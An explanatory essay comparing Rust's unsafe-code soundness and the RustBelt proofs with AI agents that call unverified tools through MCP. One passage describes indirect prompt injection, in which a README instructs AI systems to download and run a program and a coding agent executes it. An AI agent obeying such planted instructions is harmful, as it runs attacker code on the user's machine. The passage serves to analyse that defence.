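# Whether a safety guarantee survives composition: unsafe dependencies in Rust and untrusted tools in AI agents

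## What Rust promises and what an AI agent's tools are

A safety guarantee survives composition if parts that each satisfy it still do when combined into one program. This matters because most programs consist largely of other people's libraries. Rust, a programming language for fast, low-level software such as operating systems and web servers, offers an unusually precise case. Its designers promise that code written in its safe part cannot corrupt memory. But safe code constantly calls code that the compiler did not check, so the promise depends on people having wrapped that code correctly. AI agents raise a similar question. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and receives their results. It reads files or sends mail through outside tools, which often nobody has verified. In both cases, the question is whether a small, carefully reviewed core can guarantee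 anything about the whole system.

### Undefined behaviour and the checks against it

Rust's promise concerns one kind of fault, and reading freed memory is the standard example. Brown University's *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter from a teaching edition of the Rust textbook, describes a hypothetical version of Rust with a function `free` that returns memory to the system on demand. A program allocates memory for an array, stores the address in a variable `b`, calls `free(b)`, and then reads `b[0]`, the array's first element. The address left in `b` is harmless until the program reads from it, because by then the memory may hold anything. The program may crash, or it may carry on with arbitrary data and nobody notices until an attacker finds an input that exploits the mistake to take control of the machine.

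Programmers call this undefined behaviour, meaning that the language places no limits on what the program does next. Rust's official list, *Behavior considered undefined*, also includes data races (threads using the same memory without coordination while at least one of them writes) and invalid values, such as a true-or-false variable that holds neither 0 nor 1. If a Rust program calls a C function that has undefined behaviour, the entire program has it, including the Rust parts. Memory corruption, one form of undefined behaviour, accounts for about 70% of reported security vulnerabilities in low-level systems, according to Brown University.

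Real Rust gives safe code no such `free`. Each piece of memory that a program requests while running has exactly one owning variable, and the compiler inserts the instruction that releases the memory when that variable goes out of scope. If the programmer passes the value to another function, ownership moves with it, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. At any time, the compiler allows either one reference that can change a value or any number that can only read it. It does most of this work before the program runs. *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (Paaßen, Giesen and Davi, 2025) explains that where the compiler cannot know an array's size in advance, it adds a check at run time, so an access beyond the end stops the program instead of reading stray memory.

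### The keyword unsafe

Such checks are conservative, so they reject some harmless programs. Suppose a function splits a list in two and lets its caller change both halves. The halves don't overlap, so this is safe, but the compiler treats them as two changeable references to the same list and rejects the code. Brown University's *Unsafe Rust* uses this example, which comes from Rust's standard library, to explain why the language needs a way around the checks. Rust also needs one to work with hardware and with libraries written in C.

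The way out is the keyword `unsafe`. Inside an unsafe block a programmer may do five things that safe Rust forbids:

- follow a raw pointer, meaning a memory address that comes with no assurance that anything valid lies there;
- call a function whose own declaration says `unsafe`, which covers functions written in C;
- read or change a global variable that other parts of the program can also change;
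- read a field of a union, a memory slot that can hold values of different types;
- vouch for a property of a type that the compiler cannot verify, for instance that threads may pass its values between them.

All the other checks still apply. The `unsafe` keyword makes the programmer responsible for avoiding undefined behaviour, but it does not mean that the code is wrong.

### A worked example

Rust's standard library offers a function `get_unchecked`, which fetches an element from a list without testing whether the position exists. It saves a little time, and a position beyond the end causes undefined behaviour. The function below uses it to fetch one byte, and is a slight variant of the example in Rust's *Working with Unsafe*:

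```rust
fn byte_at(data: &[u8], i: usize) -> Option<u8> {
    if i < data.len() {
        // The test above makes this read valid.
        Some(unsafe { *data.get_unchecked(i) })
    } else {
        None
    }
}
```

For a list of five bytes, the valid positions are 0 to 4. A call with `i` equal to 3 passes the test and gets its byte. If `i` is 9, the test fails and the call gets `None`, Rust's way of returning no value, so the dangerous read never happens. In *Unsafe Abstractions*, withoutboats separates three roles in such code. Here, the declaration of `get_unchecked` introduces a condition that the compiler cannot check, which is that the position must exist. The `if` upholds that condition, and the body of `get_unchecked` relies on it.

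Changing `<` to `<=` lets position 5 pass the test, and the program then reads a byte past the end of the list. The edit changes only safe code outside the unsafe block, and the compiler accepts it. So a reviewer who reads only the unsafe blocks can miss the error.

The problem is worse when unsafe code relies on stored data. Rust's growable list, `Vec`, records where its memory is, how many elements it holds and how many would fit. Its unsafe code assumes the last number is correct when it writes new elements. A method that adds 1 to that number without obtaining more memory is safe Rust, but `Vec` can then write past the end of its memory. A condition that unsafe code relies on but the compiler doesn't check is called a safety invariant. Privacy limits the problem, because only code in the same module, a named section of the source, can change a private field. A reviewer therefore has to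 read the whole module and not just the unsafe block, but doesn't have to read every program that uses it.

### Sound and unsound libraries

The first line of `byte_at`, its signature, gives the types of its inputs and output. It doesn't mention `unsafe`, and callers don't need the keyword either. The compiler doesn't look at the function's body when it checks a caller. Klabnik points out in *Does unsafe undermine Rust's guarantees?* that it needs only the signatures of the functions that the code calls. A function like `byte_at`, with unsafe code inside and a safe signature, is called a safe wrapper.

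A library is sound if no safe code that uses it can cause undefined behaviour, and unsound otherwise. Microsoft's *Safety Guidelines* for Rust allow no exceptions and count a function as unsound even if the undefined behaviour is only a remote, theoretical possibility that would take "weird code" to trigger. The blog post *Unsafe in Rust* gives a minimal example, a public safe function that accepts any raw pointer and reads what it points to in an unsafe block. A program that passes it only valid pointers will run correctly, but the function is still unsound because another safe caller could pass an invalid one. The compiler accepts both this function and `byte_at`, so a person has to check whether each is sound.

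Soundness is thus a claim about every possible caller, including callers that nobody has written yet. Rust's sorted map, for example, relies on users to supply an ordering for its keys in safe code, and a careless user might supply one in which A comes before B and B before A. The map may then return nonsense, but its unsafe code must still not cause undefined behaviour. The Rustonomicon, Rust's handbook for unsafe code, describes the relation as asymmetric because safe code has to rely on any unsafe code it touches, but the author of unsafe code may not rely on arbitrary safe code.

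### The promise as a conditional

Rust programmers share code as crates, which are libraries or program packages, mostly published on the registry crates.io. A crate can include the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which makes the compiler reject any use of the `unsafe` keyword in that crate's own source. ANSSI's *General information on unsafe*, guidance from the French cybersecurity agency, requires this line in secure development except in a few listed cases.

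But the line doesn't apply to the crates underneath. The documentation for *axum 0.8.9*, a popular crate for building web servers, states that the crate forbids unsafe code and consists entirely of safe Rust. It also describes axum as a relatively thin layer on top of hyper, a crate that implements the web's transfer protocol. Hyper uses tokio, which manages concurrent tasks and network connections, and tokio calls the standard library, much of which uses unsafe code internally, according to Rust's handbook. For someone who writes a simple web server with axum, hyper is a transitive dependency, a library that the program uses only because another of its libraries does. Any crate in such a chain could contain a function like `byte_at`, with the right comparison sign or the wrong one, and the code at the top would look the same. Paaßen and colleagues note that a programmer may run unsafe code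 without knowing it.

Rust's central promise is that safe code cannot cause undefined behaviour, provided that every piece of unsafe code in the program is correctly wrapped and the compiler is correct. The handbook states the promise without these conditions: "No matter what, Safe Rust can't cause Undefined Behavior." If even one wrapper is unsound, the promise no longer covers any part of the program, though the program may still run correctly. Everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold is the trusted core, which security writers call the trusted computing base. Klabnik defends Rust on the ground that the code one has to trust in a memory-safe language is small, though never zero.

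There is a gap here that is easy to step over. The definition of soundness takes one library *L* and considers every safe program *C* that might use it:

*L* is sound if, for every safe *C*, the combination *C* + *L* has no undefined behaviour.

Rust's promise covers a program that uses many libraries at once, *C* + *L*₁ + … + *L*ₙ. Deriving it from the first statement requires an argument, which a formal proof provides for a substantial part of the language.

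The promise is also narrow. A Rust program can leak memory, wait forever, or delete the production database and still count as safe. Microsoft forbids its programmers to mark a function called `delete_database` as `unsafe`, because the keyword has a technical meaning that doesn't cover danger in general.

### How an agent uses its tools

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes an agent as a loop. Given a goal, the language model proposes an action, usually a call to a tool (an outside function or service, such as a file reader or mail sender). The surrounding software runs the tool, and the output goes into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next step. The loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue.

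A common way to attach tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported when the current version was released in July. Under the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026, *Tools*), the agent's software first sends a server the request `tools/list`. The server answers with each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool expects. A weather tool might take one argument, a location. When the model picks that tool, the software sends `tools/call` with the location, and the server runs the tool and returns a line of text about temperature and cloud for the model to read.

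The interface fixes the form of the exchange and little else. A tool may also declare a schema for its results, and the agent's software should then check the results against it. But if the schema only requires text, any text will pass. Servers may change their list of tools over time. They can also attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves, which the agent's software must treat as untrusted under the specification unless the server is trusted. According to the general principles of the Model Context Protocol, tools amount to arbitrary code execution, and the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles.

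Text in a tool's output can steer the model that reads it. In prompt injection, someone places text in data an agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Dehghantanha calls this form indirect, to distinguish it from a hostile user typing the instruction. In the survey's example, a user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. The assistant copies a project whose README file, which holds its introductory notes, contains a line telling AI systems to download and run a certain program. The model adds this step to its plan and calls the tool that executes commands, which runs the attacker's program. The tool that fetched the README returned it accurately, and the command tool ran what it received.

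### The comparison as a hypothesis

The resemblance to Rust is easy to draw up:

| In Rust | In an agent |
|---|---|
| Safe code that calls a library | Calls that the model proposes |
| The compiler | A checking layer between the model and the tools |
| A safe wrapper | A tool's interface, with any checks on arguments and results |
| Unsafe code inside the wrapper | The tool's internals |
| No undefined behaviour | No effect from a stated list of forbidden ones |

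The first row puts the model on the untrusted side, consistent with Dehghantanha's description of it as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking before anything runs. But the same survey counts the model's weights and standing instructions as part of the trusted core, so even where the model belongs is open to dispute.

The hypothesis, a conditional like Rust's, is that *if every tool's interface correctly contains the tool's internal behaviour, and every action with outside consequences passes through the checking layer, then no sequence of calls that the model proposes can produce a forbidden effect.* Security engineers call the second condition complete mediation. Rust has a published list of what counts as undefined behaviour, but for an agent somebody has to write the list of forbidden effects first. That list might be as short as "no file leaves this machine" or as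 long as a company's whole security policy.

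## The proof that safe wrappers compose

Soundness is a property of a single library, but a program uses many. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) addressed this gap with the first formal safety proof for a realistic subset of Rust. The proof was checked with Coq, software that accepts a proof only if every inference in it is valid. It concerns λRust, a small language modelled on an intermediate form inside the Rust compiler. It shows that if all the unsafe code in a λRust program lies in libraries that have each been proved sound separately, the program has no undefined behaviour, so nobody has to examine the libraries in combination.

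### Why the standard method fails

The standard proof that a language is safe has two parts. Progress means that a well-typed program, one that obeys the language's typing rules, either has finished or can take another step. Preservation means that the program is still well-typed after that step. Together they show that a well-typed program never gets stuck in an unfinished state where the language defines no next step. In λRust, an invalid memory access or a data race can leave a program stuck, so proving that a program cannot get stuck rules out both.

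The method needs typing rules that cover the whole program, but unsafe code exists for operations those rules don't cover. No rule lets the compiler conclude that the read inside `byte_at` is valid, so the method doesn't apply to that function or to any program that calls it. According to Jung and colleagues, Patina, a 2015 formalisation of Rust with partial proofs of this kind, has the same limit. Treating the standard library as a fixed list of exceptions wouldn't solve the problem, because many programmers need a little unsafe code of their own.

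### What a type means

RustBelt goes back to an older method, which gives each type a meaning that doesn't depend on the typing rules. The meaning is a predicate, a statement that is true of some values and false of others. Code has a given type if it behaves as the predicate requires, however the programmer wrote it. For Rust's true-or-false type, the predicate is short:

⟦bool⟧(*v*) holds if *v* = true or *v* = false.

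Pointers need more, because their meaning depends on what is in memory and on who may use it. RustBelt therefore writes its predicates in separation logic, a logic for programs that handle pointers. Its basic statement, *ℓ* ↦ *w*, means that the memory at address *ℓ* holds *w* and that whoever makes the statement owns that memory. The formula *P* ∗ *Q* means that *P* and *Q* both hold and that they concern separate pieces of memory. Two parts of a program therefore cannot both claim to own the same location. With some technical detail left out, the meaning of a pointer that owns a value of type T is:

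⟦own T⟧(*v*) holds if *v* is an address *ℓ* and, for some *w*, *ℓ* ↦ *w* ∗ ⟦T⟧(*w*).

Code that frees the memory gives up the claim *ℓ* ↦ *w*. After that, no proof can justify reading the location.

A changeable reference carries the same claim for a limited period, called its lifetime. When the lifetime ends, the memory goes back to its owner and must still hold a valid T. *Modular Formal Verification of Rust Programs with Unsafe Blocks* (Rahimi Foroushaani and Jacobs, 2022) gives an example of a function that breaks this condition. The function receives a changeable reference to a second reference and overwrites the second one with a null address, which points to nothing. It touches only memory that it is allowed to touch, so a check for bad memory accesses inside the function would miss the error. The failure comes later, when safe code follows the second reference. RustBelt's condition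 catches the error because null is not a valid reference.

Shared references are harder, since each type may allow different operations through them. A shared Boolean can only be read. `Cell`, a standard library type, also lets its users replace the value through a shared reference, which is safe as long as all those references stay in one thread. Its sharing predicate therefore depends on the thread. The sharing predicate for `Mutex`, a lock around a value, gives whichever thread holds the lock the right to use the value. In RustBelt, threads may share values of a type if its sharing predicate is the same for every thread.

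Jung and colleagues found an error in Rust's standard library this way. A thread that holds a lock has an object called a guard, which gives access to the locked value. The library allowed threads to share a guard even when the locked value was a `Cell`, so two threads could change the `Cell` at the same time, which is a data race. The discovery led to a fix.

### Where "for all safe clients" comes in

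A function's meaning combines the meanings of its inputs and output:

A function *f* satisfies ⟦fn(A) → B⟧ if, for every value *a* that satisfies ⟦A⟧, the call *f*(*a*) never gets stuck and any result it returns satisfies ⟦B⟧.

The proof for `byte_at` can be checked without looking at any caller. It may assume that the list is valid, but it must cover every whole number as the position. Because of the `if`, every position leads to either a byte or `None`, and both are valid results. If the check used `<=` instead of `<`, the proof would fail when the position equals the length.

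A library must be safe under every safe program that might use it. There are infinitely many such programs, so nobody can test them all. CRUST, a 2015 checker that Jung and colleagues discuss, tries every client that makes up to a fixed number of calls to a library. It rediscovered several known bugs in the standard library, but it leaves longer sequences of calls unchecked. RustBelt replaces "every safe program" with "every value that satisfies the argument's type", which a person can reason about in a finite proof.

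Two theorems justify the replacement. The first, called the fundamental theorem of logical relations, is that each typing rule of λRust remains true when its types are replaced by their meanings. Code that follows the rules can therefore pass only valid values to a library. The second, called adequacy, is that a complete program with the right meaning never gets stuck. Jung and colleagues proved both theorems, and the proofs don't have to be repeated for each library. A library with unsafe code needs only a proof that its functions satisfy the meanings of their declared types.

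Suppose a safe program *C* uses libraries *L*₁ and *L*₂, and separate proofs show that each library meets its interface. *C* type-checks assuming the libraries have their declared types. The fundamental theorem then implies that the whole program *C* + *L*₁ + *L*₂ satisfies the meaning of its type, and adequacy implies that it has no undefined behaviour. The proof for *L*₁ doesn't mention *L*₂ and remains valid if someone adds *L*₃, so each library needs only one proof, however programs combine it with others.

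The condition has to be stronger than ordinary soundness because a client that also uses *L*₂ can do things that safe code alone cannot, such as changing a value through a shared reference. Testing *L*₁ only against clients without *L*₂ would miss these cases, so two libraries can clash even though each is sound alone. RustBelt's condition covers every valid value, including values that only another library's unsafe code could have produced. But all the proofs must use the same meanings for the types that the libraries share.

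The definition also explains why the unsafe code in Rust's sorted map must not rely on the user's ordering function being consistent. The function's type requires only that it take two keys and return an answer, so a proof about the map may assume that each call returns some answer, but not that the answers agree with one another.

### Why the module is the unit of proof

A library's author can give a new type a stricter meaning than its fields suggest. To the compiler, the capacity `cap` and the length `len` of a `Vec` are just whole numbers. The full safety invariant is that `len` is at most `cap`, the stored address points to memory with room for `cap` elements, and the first `len` slots hold valid elements.

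In *The Scope of Unsafe* (2016), Ralf Jung, who later led the RustBelt paper, adds the following method to `Vec`:

```rust
pub fn evil(&mut self) {
    self.len += 2;
}
```

Suppose a list has room for four elements and holds three. After a call to `evil`, the list's recorded length is five. Safe code can now read the fourth element, which was never initialized, and the fifth, which lies outside the list's memory.

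Jung then defines a second type with the same three fields and the same `evil` method, which is harmless there because no unsafe code relies on the fields. The compiler cannot tell the two types apart, because they differ only in what `Vec`'s author means by the fields. Jung blames `evil` even though it would do no damage without the unsafe code, because anyone fixing the library would delete `evil` and leave the unsafe code alone. He adds that even academic researchers had mistakenly checked only the functions that contain unsafe code.

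A proof about `Vec`, like a careful review, therefore has to cover the whole module that can change its private fields. Private helper functions may temporarily break the condition on `len`, because code outside the module cannot call them. So Jung and colleagues proved each public function of the libraries they studied safe. If Rust had no private fields, the proof would have to cover all the code in any program that uses `Vec`.

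The Rust Project's proposal *Unsafe Fields* would let programmers mark a field such as `len` with the keyword `unsafe`. The compiler would then require an unsafe block for any use that could break the field's condition, so `evil` as written would no longer compile. A reviewer could find such code by searching for the keyword. But the comparison in `byte_at` involves no field, so a wrong sign there would still look like ordinary safe code.

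### What the theorem assumes

RustBelt's theorem is about λRust, a smaller language than Rust. λRust leaves out traits, which declare operations that many types share; trait objects, which choose among such operations while the program runs; and the clean-up that happens when a program fails partway through a function. Jung and colleagues proved that their libraries' destructors are safe. Destructors are the code that runs when a value goes out of scope, and the proof does not model how Rust calls them automatically. λRust also lacks lists of unknown size, like the one `byte_at` receives, so the argument above about that function follows RustBelt's method but isn't part of its proof. Rust had no complete formal description in 2018, and its types team is still writing a specification of the type system, according to the Rust Project.

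λRust's memory model is also simpler than real Rust's. In λRust, coordinated writes appear in the same order to every thread. Real processors can run faster under weaker ordering rules, and parts of Rust's standard library use those rules. λRust also has no separate rule about aliasing (having several pointers to the same memory). In real Rust, unsafe code can cause undefined behaviour just by writing through one pointer while another is supposed to have exclusive access, even if the memory is valid. The compiler relies on that exclusivity to optimise code. A proof in RustBelt's model doesn't rule out this kind of error.

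The theorem is about λRust, so applying it to a running program also requires assuming that the type checker enforces the rules and that the compiler translates the program correctly. The model doesn't include C, so a proof about a Rust library that calls C has to assume what the C function does. Errors at that boundary occur in practice. The researchers also translated each library into λRust by hand, sometimes with changes. For example, their version of `Mutex` uses their own simple lock instead of the operating system's.

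Even after every library has a safety proof, a user of real Rust still has to trust these assumptions, and one of them is known to be false. None of them makes the theorem circular or empty.

### The compiler bug behind cve-rs

The crate cve-rs contains no unsafe code, yet it can corrupt memory. Wiz's *RUSTSEC-2025-0028*, a copy of a public security advisory, describes it as a joke that nobody should use. The crate demonstrates common memory errors, including writing past the end of a buffer, by exploiting a compiler bug that the Rust developer Aaron Turon reported in 2015.

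The bug concerns lifetimes, which appear in Rust code as names after an apostrophe. The following function is harmless by itself:

```rust
fn shorten<'short, 'long, T>(
    _: &'short &'long (),
    x: &'long T,
) -> &'short T {
    x
}
```

The function returns its second argument, `x`, as a reference with a different lifetime. That is safe only if `'long` lasts at least as long as `'short`. The compiler infers this unwritten condition from the first argument, which is a reference to another reference. A reference like that can exist only if the inner reference lasts at least as long as the outer one.

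The problem arises when a program changes the function's type. A reference that is valid for the program's entire run, which Rust calls `'static`, can be used wherever a shorter-lived one is expected. The compiler therefore lets the program treat `shorten` as a function whose first argument has the type `&'short &'static ()`. That argument no longer mentions `'long`, so the inferred condition disappears. The program can now choose its entire run as `'short` and a few lines of code as `'long`. `shorten` then returns a reference to `x` that the compiler treats as valid for the entire run, although the program will soon free the memory behind it. Reading through the reference after that is undefined behaviour.

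λRust doesn't have this problem. Its function types can state which lifetimes must outlast which others, and its rule for calls requires the caller to satisfy those conditions. A discussion on the Rust users' forum, *Generic function failing to satisfy "any" lifetime on argument*, describes a similar repair for Rust, in which a function type keeps the original condition even after the lifetimes in it change. The Rust Project's *Assumptions on Binders* traces the bug to the absence of exactly this information. So cve-rs doesn't refute RustBelt. It shows that the real compiler accepts programs that the proved rules would reject.

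More than eleven years after Turon's report, the bug is still open. *Project Zero*, the Rust Project's plan to fix every known soundness bug in the type system, explains that the fix has been delayed because simple fixes would also make the compiler reject a good deal of valid code. The plan begins with a new trait solver, the part of the compiler that decides which function to call when several types implement the same trait (Alden, 2026, *Rust's next-generation trait solver*). The developers switched the new solver on by default in Rust's nightly test version on 22 August 2026. *Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly* (lcnr, 2026) describes it as the largest single change to the compiler since the first release. The new solver doesn't fix the remaining soundness bugs itself, but it makes the later fixes possible.

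The solver will take a little longer to reach stable Rust. The Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.100.0* (2026), published on 12 November, doesn't include it among the headline changes. *Monthly updates* (2026) from Hexcat, a company that employs several of the compiler's developers, gives version 1.101 as the target. Fixing the bug behind cve-rs also depends on a second project, which changes how the compiler represents conditions on lifetimes. The Rust Project's *Next-Gen Region Constraints* lists the bug among those the project should help fix. In September, Hexcat reported that the developers had worked out solutions to two of the project's remaining problems but had not yet implemented them.

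This weakens Rust's promise mainly when the code's author is malicious. A programmer is unlikely to write the trick by accident, and the Rust Project reports that bugs of this kind have rarely if ever affected systems in use. But someone who wants to corrupt memory can do so from a crate that forbids unsafe code, so the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` does not protect against a malicious author.

### Which libraries have proofs

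By 2018, Jung and colleagues had proofs for λRust versions of ten library components. Six are types that allow changes to shared data or count the references to it: `Cell`, `RefCell`, `Mutex`, `RwLock`, `Rc` and `Arc`. The other four are functions: one swaps two values, one starts a thread, one runs two tasks in parallel, and one temporarily takes a value out from behind a reference. Two of the ten components come from crates outside the standard library. The ten do not include `Vec`, although the model can express it.

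These pieces of code are small, but they were a sensible choice because several of them break Rust's basic rule that a program may share data or change it but not both at once. That made them the most likely places for the approach to fail. The proof for `Mutex` was delicate. A thread can take a lock and then lose track of the guard, in which case the code that releases the lock never runs. The obvious predicate for `Mutex` would give that thread permanent ownership of the contents, and the lock's original owner could never get them back. Jung and colleagues had to use a predicate that lets the thread borrow the contents for a limited lifetime instead.

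Proofs by hand in Coq don't scale easily to a registry full of crates. Rahimi Foroushaani and Jacobs proposed a more automatic approach using VeriFast, a verification tool for C and Java that they were extending to Rust. VeriFast goes through a function's possible paths with symbols in place of actual values, so one symbolic run covers many real ones. It takes the meanings of Rust's types from RustBelt, and the programmer adds further conditions as annotations in the code. VeriFast checks one function at a time, and where that function calls another, it relies on the other's declared conditions. In their 2022 report, this was still a partly implemented plan that focused first on raw pointers.

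Other tools prove different properties of Rust programs, and their results are easily mistaken for proofs of memory safety. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (Britton, Pak and Potanin, 2026) presents a tool that moves a block of code into a new function and can then generate a Coq proof that the program still behaves as before. On twenty benchmarks, it produced proofs for the cases that used a supported part of the language. Such a proof would not reveal an unsound wrapper, because a program that behaves as before keeps any errors it already had. The paper also applies the proofs only to selected cases, not entire codebases.

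### Cutting a crate into pieces for review

Most crates will not get a formal proof soon, but reviewers can follow the same structure. In *Characterizing Unsafe Code Encapsulation In Real-world Rust Systems*, Rao, Yang and Xu (2024) propose using an "unsafety isolation graph" to divide a crate into small units that a person can check separately. Its nodes are functions marked `unsafe`, safe functions with unsafe code inside, and constructors (functions that create a value of some type). One kind of edge connects a function to the unsafe functions it calls, and another connects a constructor to the methods that work on the values it creates. The graph omits unsafe functions that nothing in the crate calls, since the crate doesn't wrap them.

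Each unsafe function comes with a set of requirements, *RS*. For example, `Vec` has an unsafe method `set_len` that changes the recorded length. It requires that the new length not exceed the capacity and that all the newly included elements already hold valid values. Each safe caller ensures a set of properties, *VS*. In the simplest case, the reviewer checks that

*RS*(unsafe function) ⊆ *VS*(safe caller),

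so that the caller ensures everything that the unsafe function requires. In `byte_at`, the requirement is that the position be less than the length, and the `if` ensures it. When the safe caller is a method, its constructor may have done part of the work, and the condition becomes

*RS*(unsafe function) ⊆ *VS*(method) ∪ *VS*(constructor).

Rao and colleagues distinguish nine such patterns by whether the caller and the unsafe function are methods and whether their constructors are safe. Patterns with an unsafe constructor are the hardest to judge, because the outcome depends partly on promises made by whoever created the value. The method leaves out safe functions that call only other safe functions, which removes most of a typical crate from the review.

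Applying the graph to four operating-system projects revealed two recurring problems. Developers had written unsafe constructors without stating what callers must ensure, so a reviewer couldn't tell whether the methods that depended on them were sound. They had also overlooked that Rust code with access to a type's fields can create a value by filling them in directly, which bypasses the constructor and its conditions.

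However, the graph has a gap of its own, because it omits methods like `evil`. Suppose a type stores a list and a position. Its constructor rejects positions beyond the end, and a method `current` fetches the element at that position with `get_unchecked`. The second formula holds because the constructor ensured what the unsafe function requires. Then someone adds a safe method `advance` that increases the position by 1 without a check. Because `advance` neither contains nor calls unsafe code, the procedure that Rao and colleagues describe leaves it out of the graph. The formula still holds, but calling `advance` and then `current` can read past the end of the list.

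A proof in RustBelt's style would catch the error, because `advance` would have to preserve the condition on the position like every other public method. Reviewers can catch it by adding to each unit every function in the module that can change a field the unsafe code relies on. This makes the units larger, but they can still be much smaller than the crate.

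## Sound libraries that become unsound together

Proving each library sound separately shows that they are sound together only if every proof gives the shared types the same meaning. In April 2015, a few weeks before the first stable release of Rust, its developers learned that two parts of the standard library relied on incompatible assumptions, so safe code that used both could read freed memory.

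### The lost guard

A thread normally cannot borrow a local variable from the function that starts it, because the function might return first and free the variable. The library function `thread::scoped` allowed such borrowing. It started the thread and returned a guard whose destructor made the caller wait until the thread had finished. While the guard existed, the compiler treated the variable as borrowed and prevented the caller from freeing it. Rust's *Struct std::thread::JoinGuard*, a documentation page from February 2015, describes this wait as "necessary to ensure memory safety".

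The other part was `Rc`, a pointer that lets several owners share a value. `Rc` counts the owners and destroys the value when the count reaches zero. Combined with `RefCell`, which allows changes to shared data, it lets a program build a value that owns itself. The following function is adapted from one by Beingessner (2015), in *Pre-Pooping Your Pants With Rust*:

```rust
fn safe_forget<T>(item: T) {
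    struct Knot<T> {
        item: T,
        itself: RefCell<Option<Rc<Knot<T>>>>,
    }
    let first = Rc::new(Knot { item, itself: RefCell::new(None) });
    let second = Rc::clone(&first);
    *first.itself.borrow_mut() = Some(second);
}
```

The reference count is 1 after `Rc::new` and 2 after `Rc::clone`. The last line moves `second` into the value it points to. When the function ends, `first` is dropped and the count falls to 1. The remaining pointer is inside that value, where nothing else can reach it, so the count never reaches zero and `item`'s destructor never runs.

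A program could then do this:

```rust
fn count() {
    let mut data = Box::new(0);
    let guard = thread::scoped(|| {
        *data += 1;
    });
    safe_forget(guard);
}
```

`Box::new(0)` allocates memory for a number, and the new thread borrows it. `safe_forget` discards the guard without running its destructor, so `count` doesn't wait for the thread. With the guard gone, the borrow has ended under the compiler's rules. `count` then returns and frees the memory, possibly before the thread has read the number and added 1. The thread can therefore access freed memory even though the program contains no `unsafe` keyword.

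Each library was sound without the other. In *Changing the rules of Rust*, withoutboats writes that the core language cannot lose a value without running its destructor; only library functions can. So apart from some known bugs in how Rust handled failing destructors, a safe program that used `thread::scoped` but no such function could not lose the guard. A program that used `Rc` without scoped threads could create reference cycles, but these would only leak memory.

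### How Rust chose Rc

The Rust Project's proposal settled the matter in favour of `Rc`. Under it, destructors may fail to run, and a type is at fault if it causes undefined behaviour when its destructor doesn't run. The proposal also allowed safe code to call `mem::forget`, which, like `safe_forget`, discards a value without running its destructor. Rust's developers had previously marked `mem::forget` as `unsafe`, and Beingessner reports that many programmers took this to mean that destructors were guaranteed to run. According to the proposal, Rust had never guaranteed this.

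The developers could instead have forbidden all cycles, but that would probably have made `Rc` too limited to be useful. They could also have added a marker called `Leak` for types that a program may safely lose. The guard would have lacked the marker, so it could not have been stored in an `Rc`. But library authors would have had to mention `Leak` in a great deal of generic code (code that works for many types), and the first stable release was three weeks away. Withoutboats, who wasn't there, would probably have added `Leak` and suspects that the deadline influenced the decision.

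The new rule also affected a planned `Vec` method that removes a range of elements one at a time. During the removal, some slots no longer hold valid elements, and the destructor of the object doing the removing was supposed to tidy up at the end. If a program lost that object without running its destructor, it could read an element whose memory it had already freed. Beingessner's one-line repair shortens the `Vec`'s recorded length before the removal begins. If the destructor never runs, the program loses some elements but cannot reach an invalid one.

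The rule that favoured `Rc` also created a problem for it. A program could repeatedly copy an `Rc` and forget the copy, which raises its reference count without using more memory. The count had been assumed safe from overflow because no computer has room for that many pointers. *Leaking*, a chapter of the Rustonomicon, explains that the count could wrap round and later reach zero while pointers to the value still exist. The standard library now stops the program before that happens.

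### How today's scoped threads avoid the problem

Scoped threads came back in August 2022, when Rust (2022) announced version 1.63. Rust's *3151 scoped threads* (2019), the proposal behind them, replaces the guard with a closure, a piece of code that the caller passes as an argument:

```rust
fn count() {
    let mut data = Box::new(0);
    thread::scope(|s| {
        s.spawn(|| {
            *data += 1;
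        });
    });
}
```

The function `thread::scope` runs the closure and lends it `s`, an object for starting threads. In the source code of Rust's standard library, `scope` tracks how many threads are running, and after the closure ends, it waits until none are before returning to `count`. If the closure fails partway, `scope` catches the failure, still waits for the threads, and then passes the failure on. The caller never owns anything whose destructor has to run. It can forget the handle that `spawn` returns, and `scope` will still wait.

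The closure works badly for asynchronous tasks, which pause and resume and may outlive the call that started them. Rust's *Immobile types and guaranteed destructors*, an accepted goal for 2026 and 2027, therefore revives the 2015 idea under the name `Forget`. Types could opt out of being forgettable, which would make a guard like the old one safe. Such a guard needs the guarantee defined in WG-async's *Design meeting 2024-05-23* (2024), that the lifetime limiting an object can end only after the object's destructor has run. A program that loops forever satisfies this guarantee because the lifetime never ends.

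The rule is much harder to change now than it was in 2015. Existing generic functions may forget any value they receive, and their signatures don't show this. Withoutboats doubts that Rust can add the restriction without breaking such code or requiring new notation in most generic interfaces.

### Other conflicts

*Soundness conflicts* (Ralf Jung, 2022), an issue opened in November 2022 on the Rust project's repository for unsafe code guidelines, collects pairs of libraries that are sound separately but unsound together. It lists eight conflicts or groups of conflicts, including the one from 2015. The list covers only cases that people happened to notice, so it doesn't show how common such conflicts are.

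One entry concerns the crates replace_with and partial-borrow. Normally, code that holds a changeable reference to a value can alter or replace the value, but it can't move the value out and leave nothing in its place. The crate replace_with relaxes this rule by moving the value out, passing it to a function that the caller supplies, and putting the result back. If that function fails, there is nothing to put back, so the crate makes its user provide for that case. This makes replace_with sound alone. But partial-borrow is sound only if no code can move a value out through a changeable reference, and replace_with does this.

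Participants in a forum discussion, *Adding functions to temporarily take ownership of a mutable reference to std::mem*, disagreed about what to do. One argued that at least one of the two crates must be wrong, because programmers should be able to combine safe interfaces without knowing how they are implemented. Another suggested that partial-borrow should require its users to write `unsafe`, to acknowledge that it relies on guarantees safe Rust doesn't provide. A third reply pointed out that replace_with also conflicts with the Rustonomicon's recommended method for handling certain data from C. That counts against replace_with, but it doesn't settle which rule Rust should adopt.

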